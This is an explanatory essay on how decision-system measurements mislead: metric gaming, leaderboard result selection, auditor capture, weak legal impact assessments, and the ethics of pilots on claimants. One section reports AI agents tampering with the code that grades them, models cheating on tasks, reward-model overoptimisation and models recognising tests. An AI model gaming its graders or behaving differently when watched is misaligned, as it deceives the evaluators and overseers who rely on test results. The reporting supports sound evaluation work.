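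Sellers can also raise a score by running many tests and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking of chatbots before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study, but chance would inflate the published score of any seller who selects results this way.

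A company can also choose a friendly auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the firms that checked their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for randomly chosen factories. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them at random, and other staff repeated some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. This is unusually direct evidence that an auditor's findings depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, although the experiment changed several things at once and can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness.

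### AI systems that recognise tests

A product can also behave differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a grader that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be longer. A model trained against that grader will write longer answers that are no more informative. The paper did not cover models that manipulate their graders, because models in 2022 were not capable enough to do so, but it warned that later ones might be.

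AI systems now optimise the metrics used to judge them. AI agents have tampered with the code that grades them, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), by the security company Gray Swan, shows that some models cheat on tasks far more often than others. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), and other evaluators have also seen leading models consider that they might be in a test. Such a model doesn't necessarily act differently, but a good result is weaker evidence of how it will act in use. An agency that tests a language model on benefit claims should make the test claims look exactly like real ones, and keep checking a random sample of the model's decisions after launch.

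### Defences against gaming

Withholding a metric helps most against people who get few chances to learn it. In Kenya, when participants did not know the formula, they changed the rewarded behaviours in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Secrecy is less effective against anyone who can try repeatedly or has a friend inside the organisation. Evaluators can also replace test questions regularly, but results from different years are then hard to compare unless some questions stay the same, and those questions eventually leak. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics alongside people's own accounts, because faking all of them at once is harder.

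Random inspection works even if everyone knows the rule. If faking a record brings a gain of g, and an inspector checks a share q of records and imposes a penalty F for each fake, faking doesn't pay when

q × F > g.

If someone gains £500 by cheating and 2% of records are checked, the penalty has to exceed £25,000 to deter it. A penalty that large may suit a contract with a supplier, but it would be cruel to impose it on claimants, because some will have made honest mistakes. It is often better to look for offices that cheat. If an office has faked 10% of its records, a recheck of 30 at random has a 96% chance of including at least one fake. In Colombia, where whole neighbourhoods had identical answers, a few repeat visits by outsiders would probably have been enough to detect the cheating.

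Designers can also rely on features that are hard to fake, as the robust rule did. They don't need an experiment as large as the one in Kenya to find them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards, and the guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the difficulty of changing each behaviour, as measured in the experiment. Using the guesses improved the simulated results for one trait and made almost no difference for the other. But dropping every feature that people can change would be a mistake, because some carry useful information. The features hardest to fake, such as age or place of birth, are ones people can't change, so a lender that used only those would be hard to cheat but would give rejected applicants no way to qualify.

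The best defence, when possible, is to reward something that causes the outcome. A student who studies to raise their score on a good exam also learns the subject. If a lender gives points for paying off existing debts, borrowers who chase the points probably become safer. But the lender has to know what causes repayment, which it can't learn from a predictive model. A borrower may also pay off one debt by secretly taking on another.

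### Secrecy and due process

Secrecy conflicts with people's right to understand and challenge decisions about them. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. In Houston, Texas, the school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low ratings. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead, because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district later settled.

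In the Colombian case, the danger came from giving the formula to officials who could also change the answers, because they controlled the interviews and the data entry and too few outsiders were checking. The bunching began soon after they received the formula, which gives some support to the argument, often made by officials who refuse to explain a system, that fraudsters would benefit. But the jump seemed smaller where citizens were better informed.

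The Kenyan results suggest that an agency can measure and reduce the accuracy it loses by disclosing its decision rule. With a rule designed for disclosure, the loss was 9.3%. An agency might reasonably reject that loss in a system that screens for organised fraud but accept it in one that decides whether a family can pay its rent. It can also separate the information claimants need from the information cheats need. To contest a decision, a claimant needs to know which facts counted, how much they counted and whether they were correct. The agency can still keep secret which claims it will pick for random inspection next week without denying anyone a fair hearing.

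## Do legally required assessments measure real effects?

Legally required assessments mostly do not measure real effects. Governments increasingly require organisations to assess a decision system before using it, but these assessments are usually written forecasts. When the rules require numbers, the numbers mostly describe the software's output. None of the main rules in Canada, the European Union or the United States requires an organisation to show before launch that people fare better with the system than without it.

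The idea of legally required impact assessments comes from environmental law. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but they can still approve a harmful one. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Impact assessments for AI mostly follow this model.

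| Who must act | Document required | Measurement required before use |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian federal departments | Scored questionnaire | Tests of the data and model for bias |
| EU public bodies, lenders and some insurers | Assessment of risks to fundamental rights, from December 2027 | None by the organisation using the system, though its supplier must test it |
| US federal agencies | Impact assessment for high-impact AI | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
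| New York City employers | Yearly bias audit | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race |

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about effects on people and the environment account for up to 52 of the risk points, and questions about the data the system uses account for up to 55.

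Write R for the risk points and M for the safeguard points. The final score is

- R, if M is below 80% of 77 (61.6 points)
- 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more.

Dividing the final score by 169 gives a percentage, which sets the impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists what each level triggers. In the version in force in 2024, the main differences were:

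| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

(At levels II to IV, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.)

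Suppose a benefits agency's system gets 90 risk points and 61 safeguard points. It scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. One more safeguard point would lower the score to 45% and move the system to Level II, where the 2024 rules would have let the software decide claims with no person involved.

Failing to investigate a risk can also make a system look safer, because the instructions tell departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. If the agency lost 6 of its 90 risk points this way, it would score just under 50%. It could also reach the 15% discount without consulting anybody, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 safeguard points.

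Canada's immigration department published an assessment of software that sorts applications for visitor visas. The software can find applicants eligible in the simplest cases, but only an officer can refuse anyone. The department rated it Level II, based on the total points for the answers officials chose to questions such as how severe a decision's effects would be and how easily someone could reverse it. The department had used the software on some applications since 2018, so it had results to draw on, but an answer earns the same points whether it is based on results or on a guess. The department also couldn't tell from its records whether the people its officers refused would have gone home on time, which is the problem of selective labels again.

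Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the system has no results yet, and again before launch. The directive's other requirements come closer to measuring effects. Departments must test the data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, and publish information on how effective the system is. The 2024 version did not require them to compare those outcomes with those of the process the system replaced.

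### Europe's assessment and its rules on live tests

The EU AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers don't have to do this assessment, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk.

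The assessment has to describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. A benefits agency could fill this in using its supplier's information, without testing the system on any past claims. The agency must then notify the regulator of the results, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval.

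These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Organisations will be able to reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already write, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This will save work, but may also make it easier to complete the assessment without much thought. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, suppliers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

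The Act's rules on real-world testing have more to do with measurement. Article 60 lets a supplier test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. The supplier can do this alone or with an organisation that might use the system. The regulator must approve a plan, and the supplier must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses. The July regulation extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and did not postpone the article. It gave member states until August 2027 to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

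The consent rule protects people but limits what a test can show. An agency can randomly assign the claimants who agree and get a fair comparison among them. But the test won't measure effects on those who refuse, and they may be the people who most distrust the agency or have the most to lose from a mistake. Article 60 also permits live tests but doesn't require suppliers to run them.

### The American federal rules

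In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memo, a system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply a set of minimum practices to such systems or stop using them.

As written, these practices come closest to requiring measurement. Agencies must test a system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, even if the supplier won't share its code or data. They must also write an impact assessment that covers expected benefits, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs, and someone who did not build the system must review it. But an agency can support the benefits it expects with "qualitative analysis" instead of numbers, and the memorandum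 does not require a comparison group.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt in where possible. The exemption makes it easier to collect evidence before a full launch, but people in a pilot may have less protection than those who encounter the system later.

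### New York City's impact ratio

The bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 is a calculation rather than a forecast. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

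The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection process disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

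The ratio does not show whether the tool picks suitable people. A lottery would have a ratio close to 1, and so would a tool that rejected the best candidates in every group equally often. The ratio also does not account for chance. If the tool selected 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten even if the tool treated both groups alike. If it selected 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the gap would almost never arise by chance.

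For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, although an employer may interview far fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 70 of them are men, 7% of men and 3% of women are selected, and the ratio falls to 0.43, which the published audit would not show.

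The audits also leave out age, disability, and anyone who gave up before the tool assessed them. They don't estimate what would have happened without the tool, so they can't show whether it has narrowed or widened the gap that the employer's recruiters used to produce.

### What the published audits contained

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for well over a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

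It's hard to tell how many of the others broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. An employer who believes that recruiters weigh the score equally with a CV can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". This discretion may also bias the published results, because an employer whose tool has a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

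Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in their audits were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. These findings can both be true because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one below 0.8.

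Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 200 applicants are known to be Black and the tool selects 50 of them, or 25%. If the most-selected group has a rate of 30%, the ratio is a reassuring 0.83. But if another 100 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black, the true rate could be anywhere from 50/300 to 150/300, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.67. Gerchick and colleagues used this method and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

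Some audits did not measure the tool's effects on real applicants. The law allows "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random. An employer can also publish an audit of data pooled from several companies, which may include little or none of its own. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to include results from the same analyses.

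Employers choose their auditors, and the same arrangement led to false pollution readings in Gujarat. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Enforcement in New York and repeal in Colorado

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors reviewed the same audits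 and found at least 17 possible problems.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a larger budget and a new commissioner who has made automated decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more complete ones, but they will still report the same ratio. Separately, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a broader study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

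Colorado dropped its required assessments before any company had to complete one. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. After a series of delays, the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that removes both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law keeps requirements on disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removes many important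 safety and testing requirements. The required records could help researchers study effects later, but companies no longer have to assess those effects themselves.

### Do assessments change decisions?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI impact assessments change what organisations do. Canada assigns AI systems to impact levels using questionnaire scores, but the officials who fill in the questionnaire know where the cut-offs are and can adjust their answers, much as local officials did with Colombia's poverty score. This could bias a comparison of systems that scored just above 50% with those just below, the method researchers used to study Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

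Older kinds of assessment offer some evidence. In 2008 the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two American departments assessed the privacy risks of putting radio chips in travel documents. Both departments were subject to the same law, but the State Department's assessment was cursory and the Department of Homeland Security's was much more thorough. Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to Homeland Security's privacy experts, who had influence inside the department, and to its outside advisers. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a legal duty to write an assessment achieves little unless capable people have the authority to act on it.

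Critics argue that most AI assessments lack those conditions. The organisation that wants the system usually answers the questions, and it can treat them as a formality. The people affected rarely have much say, as the 10 points for consultation in Canada illustrate. Even a well-intentioned official may not know the answers, because nobody has measured the outcomes. Some governments have not made assessment compulsory. A state audit of New York City's use of AI found that agencies' risk assessments were partly voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

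Defenders reply that even a forecast can be useful if it comes early enough. An official who has to explain during the design phase how claimants can appeal may notice the lack of an appeal process while it is still easy to add one. Assessments can also give someone a chance to refuse to go ahead, as with the Treasury Board approval required for Canada's Level IV systems. In Australia, a compulsory public form with a question about the calculation and its legal basis would have made it harder to leave income averaging out of the Robodebt proposal, although officials determined to hide the change could have given a misleading answer.

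Publishing the assessments also helps. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2021 that companies' wish to avoid liability and protect profits would often undermine honest assessment, but that the documents could still help governments learn. New York's experience supports both points. The audits are poor measurements, but Gerchick and colleagues could identify their faults only because the law required employers to publish them.

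The critics are right that these assessments are weak evidence of a system's effects, but the defenders have a good case for requiring them anyway, as long as nobody treats a completed form as proof of safety. Regulators could make the forecasts much more useful by requiring figures that someone can check later. For example, if a benefits agency forecasts that its software will wrongly stop no more than 2% of payments, compared with 3% under the old process, a pilot can show whether it was right, whereas almost no result could disprove a forecast of "moderate" impact.

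## How should one decide when the measurements are unreliable?

An organisation that distrusts its measurements must still choose whether to deploy a decision system, test it further, limit its use or reject it. It can compare what would happen under each option if the system were good and if it were harmful. Even a rough comparison shows when a doubtful test result is worth acting on. But arithmetic can't settle how much one person's loss should count against another's gain, or whether the organisation may take the risk at all.

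### What a test is worth

Suppose a benefits agency is considering software that helps decide claims. Judging by similar systems, it thinks there is a 70% chance that the software is good and a 30% chance that it is harmful. Compared with the existing process, a good system would be worth 10 and a harmful one −20, in whatever unit the agency uses to add up benefits and harms. Deploying the software untested is worth, on average,

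0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

The agency could instead run a pilot and deploy the software only if it passes. Suppose 80% of good systems and 20% of harmful ones would pass. If the supplier finds out what the pilot measures and tunes the software to it, the pass rate for harmful systems might also rise to 80%.

| What the agency does | Chance of deploying a good system | Chance of deploying a harmful system | Average value |
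|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the software | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Deploys it untested | 70% | 30% | 1 |
| Follows an honest test | 56% | 6% | 4.4 |
| Follows a gamed test | 56% | 24% | 0.8 |

The ungamed test adds 3.4, even though it turns away one good system in five. Following the gamed test is worse than ignoring it, because good and harmful systems pass it equally often and the agency in effect rejects a fifth of all systems at random. If the agency doesn't know about the gaming, it will also think that a system that passes has a 90% chance of being good, when the chance is still 70%.

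Suspicion alone is a poor reason to ignore a test. If q is the probability that the supplier has gamed the test, following it is worth 4.4 − 3.6q, which is better than deploying the software untested unless q is above 94%. If the agency instead starts out believing there is only a 60% chance that the software is good, deploying it untested is worth −2, so the agency should reject it unless a test result justifies deploying it. Following a gamed test is then worth −1.6, because it leads the agency to deploy software it would otherwise have rejected.

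Further testing helps most when it replaces a bad test. In the original example, a second honest pilot, independent of the first, would add at most 0.16. If the first pilot passes, the agency should deploy regardless of the second result, because a pass and a failure cancel out and leave the chance at 70%. An honest pilot after a gamed one would add the full 3.4.

Tests also cost money and take time. Suppose the pilot costs 1 and takes up one of the five years the software would be in use. The honest test is then worth 0.8 × 4.4 − 1 ≈ 2.5, still more than deploying the software untested. The gamed test is worth −0.4, so the agency would do better to reject the software without testing it.

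### What the sum leaves out

The total would be the same whether a harmful system harmed every claimant a little or caused a few families to lose their homes. An agency can give severe harm more weight, which can change the decision. If a harmful system counts as −100, deploying is worth −0.4 even after an honest pass.

Whether the agency can undo the harm matters just as much. It can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction. Suppose it could always recognise a harmful system and withdraw it after it had done a tenth of the damage. Deploying a system untested would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, more than following the honest test. If the agency recognised only half of the harmful systems, the figure would fall to 3.7.

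Somebody also has to choose the 10 and the −20. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on such a choice. It uses survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that pays $100 a year to households that seem poor. Surveying a household to find out how poor it is costs about $13. A typical programme might survey 20% of households and pay 5%. This split between surveys and payments was already efficient if the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible.

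The researchers then changed only the definition of success, using a standard measure from development economics that gives each dollar more weight the poorer the recipient is. With their settings, a dollar counts roughly eight times as much for a household with half the income. By this measure, the same programme paid too many households and surveyed too few, and a new programme should have spent much of its early budget on surveys.

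Officials usually make such choices out of public view, but voters can make them too. In 2020 Californians rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. According to Liu and colleagues, advocacy groups had warned that the assessments could be inaccurate and biased. A benefits agency can't hold a referendum on every system, but it can publish the values it assigns to outcomes and show which changes to them would reverse its decision. In the example, deploying a system untested stops being worthwhile once the value assigned to a harmful system falls below −23.

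### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics think a good test result is not enough to justify certain systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues examine systems that help decide how to treat people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They looked closely at eight, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection score, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all of them. The flaws include poor proxies, gaming, and the lack of any effective way to contest a decision.

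In one thought experiment, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Accidents fall at first, so an early evaluation would favour the score. But families move to neighbourhoods that score better, and teenagers who fail can't find out why, so they can't appeal effectively.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so anyone who wants to use one must first show that it avoids the flaws. They demand more of governments than of companies, and more of systems that impose burdens, have severe consequences or leave people no alternative. They have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would do serious harm.

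Defenders of prediction reply that the existing process does harm too. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and they report the argument that official rules are often crude, rarely tested and open to lobbying. When Amsterdam shelved Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who also had biases.

Delaying a useful system can also harm people. In the Colorado child-protection trial, children whose teams could see the risk score had about 0.04 fewer injury admissions per child than the other children. If that difference is real, withholding the score from the teams of 1,000 such children would lead to about 40 more admissions. This estimate is uncertain, but so are many estimates of the harm a new system might do.

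The critics have the better argument about who should produce the evidence. It should be the agency and its supplier, because they hold the data, choose the metrics and decide when to launch, while a claimant usually sees only one decision. How strong the evidence must be is a separate question. If the benefits agency demanded 95% certainty that the software was good, it would reject the software even after an honest pass, which gives 90% certainty, and lose an average gain of 4.4. The agency should also have to publish the error rates of its existing process, so that this process faces the same scrutiny as the software.

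### When more resources beat better predictions

An organization that rejects a system can still change its current practice. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published categories, like those used to decide who got the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. An agency can also spend the money it would have spent on the system on helping more people.

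Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out when this does more good. Let α be the share of people who can get help, and γ the correlation between the predicted and actual benefit of helping each person. Perdomo compares a small increase in each:

prediction-access ratio = gain from helping more people / gain from better predictions.

In a simple model where benefits follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about γ/α. Suppose a tutoring scheme has places for 2% of students, so α is 0.02, and its model explains 4% of the variation in how much they benefit, so γ is 0.2, the square root of 0.04. The ratio is then about 10, and adding places is the better choice unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal increase in γ. With fewer places, the ratio would be higher and the case for adding more would be stronger.

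*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) found a similar pattern in real German data. It predicted how long 274,515 jobseekers would stay out of work. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The predictions were weak, so an employment office would have had to check about 40% of jobseekers to catch three-quarters of these long spells. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than a complex model did, and the office could make up the difference by checking more people. Better predictions helped most when the existing ones were almost useless or almost perfect.

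Perdomo's result applies to help that benefits most people who get it, and it requires a good idea of the costs. It does not support expanding fraud investigations, where each extra case may burden an innocent person. Expanding help is also not always better than improving targeting. The Ethiopian simulation favoured better data under one definition of success, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study in which outreach to prevent evictions worked much better when it targeted individuals rather than neighbourhoods.

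### Trials on people who cannot refuse

In the example, the reliable test is a pilot on real claimants, who can't take their claim to another agency. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* sets out problems that the scholar Stéphane Baele identified in social experiments. Researchers may cause harm they did not foresee, treat equal people unequally, fail to ask for consent, use people as a means to knowledge, or take no responsibility for the damage they cause.

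*Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces political scientists' use of field experiments without consent to the 1920s, when a researcher in Chicago sent voting information to randomly chosen districts. But an untested benefits system can do much more harm than a leaflet about voting, because it can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

Yet people often object to a trial comparing two policies when they would accept either one untested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), by Meyer, Heck and colleagues, reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director printed it on every doctor's badge, others that the director put up posters, and others that the director tried both at random to see which saved more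 lives. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), they rated the badges 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the trial 2.7.

The researchers analysed participants' comments from four studies. Among those who read about a trial, 18% complained that nobody had told the patients or asked for their consent. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although the patients had no say there either. Another 24% objected to experimentation itself, for example by comparing patients to guinea pigs. Some participants also assumed that experts already knew, or should know, what works. Health professionals reacted much as the public did.

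Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a trial that hands out one or the other at random, even if nobody dislikes trials. When they allowed for this in seven of the nine scenarios, the aversion to experiments disappeared. They also thought the hospital trial made the director look worse, because it was the only case in which the director knew of two ways to save lives but gave each patient just one.

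In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a trial comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the trial below the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the trial but to neither policy. This aversion to trials is real but far from universal, since 37% ranked the trial as the best option. The ratings were opinions about invented cases, mostly from people recruited online, and claimants who depend on a benefit might feel differently.

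If nobody knows which of two processes is better, and an agency may impose either on everyone, trying each on half of the claimants seems no worse than imposing one on all of them. Fewer people bear the risk, and everyone can gain from the result. This argument fails if the agency already has good evidence that one process is worse. The agency must also protect the people in the trial. It can announce the trial publicly, have an independent body approve it, let people choose the old process where possible, and keep paying claimants until a member of staff has checked any decision to stop their money. It should also compensate those it harms. When there is too little help for everyone, allocating places by lottery is fair and also creates a comparison group.

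### Safeguards and what each protects against

No single safeguard covers every way in which a measurement can mislead.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | Managers who explain away a bad result | The threshold uses the wrong metric |
| Reversible steps | Harm that appears early and that the agency can repair | The harm is slow or permanent |
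| Expiry date | A system that continues out of habit | The old process no longer exists |
| Outside evaluator | Gaming and selective reporting | The supplier chooses or pays the evaluator |
| Right of appeal | Mistakes in individual cases | People don't know about the mistake or can't afford to fight it |
| Kept comparison group | Slow harm and changing conditions | The group is too small, or staff neglect the old process |

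A fixed threshold restrains an agency that has become attached to a project, but it doesn't stop gaming and may even give the supplier a target. An outside evaluator with its own test protects better against gaming. In the example, replacing the gamed test with one that hasn't been gamed raises the average value from 0.8 to 4.4. Outside evaluation works best before launch. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model after researchers at one hospital published poor results for it, according to Wang and colleagues' project website, but by then hundreds of hospitals had used it.

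Reversible steps limit how many people a bad system affects. An expiry date puts the burden of proof back on the agency, because the system stops unless someone makes a new case for it. The agency can realistically let the system stop only if it keeps enough trained staff to do the work without the software.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes that don't show up in averages. Wang and colleagues argue that a person needs an explanation, access to the data and someone with the power to change the decision, and they found that none of the eight systems they examined provided this satisfactorily. Appeals also take staff time. Suppose software saves half an hour on each of 10,000 claims, for a total of 5,000 hours. If 1,000 people appeal and each appeal takes four hours, 80% of the saving disappears. An agency that leaves appeals out of its forecast counts the time saved by not correcting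 mistakes as efficiency. Since many people never appeal, the agency also needs to recheck a random sample of decisions.

Of these safeguards, only a comparison group kept after launch continues to measure the system's effect. Suppose the agency randomly assigns 5% of claims to the old process, under which 5% of claimants suffer some harm. The agency would need about 78,000 claims, including about 3,900 under the old process, to detect reliably that the software has cut the harm rate to 4%. A large agency could reach that number quickly and then keep watching for changes.

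The group of claims handled in the old way also helps keep the model accurate. If help prompted by the software prevents evictions, the families it helped will look low-risk in the new records, and a model retrained on those records may stop flagging similar families. Those claims show what happens without that help. Raji and colleagues add that comparing outcomes before and after a launch can support only a crude decision to keep or drop a system. An agency that also records each score and decision can see whether the fault lies in the prediction, in how staff respond to it, or in the help on offer.

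Keeping a comparison group raises the same ethical problem as a trial, because some claimants get a process that may be worse. The agency can draw a new group at random each month so that nobody stays in it for long. If the evidence clearly favours one process, the agency should move everyone to it, and start a new comparison only when the software or conditions have changed enough to make it uncertain again which process is better.
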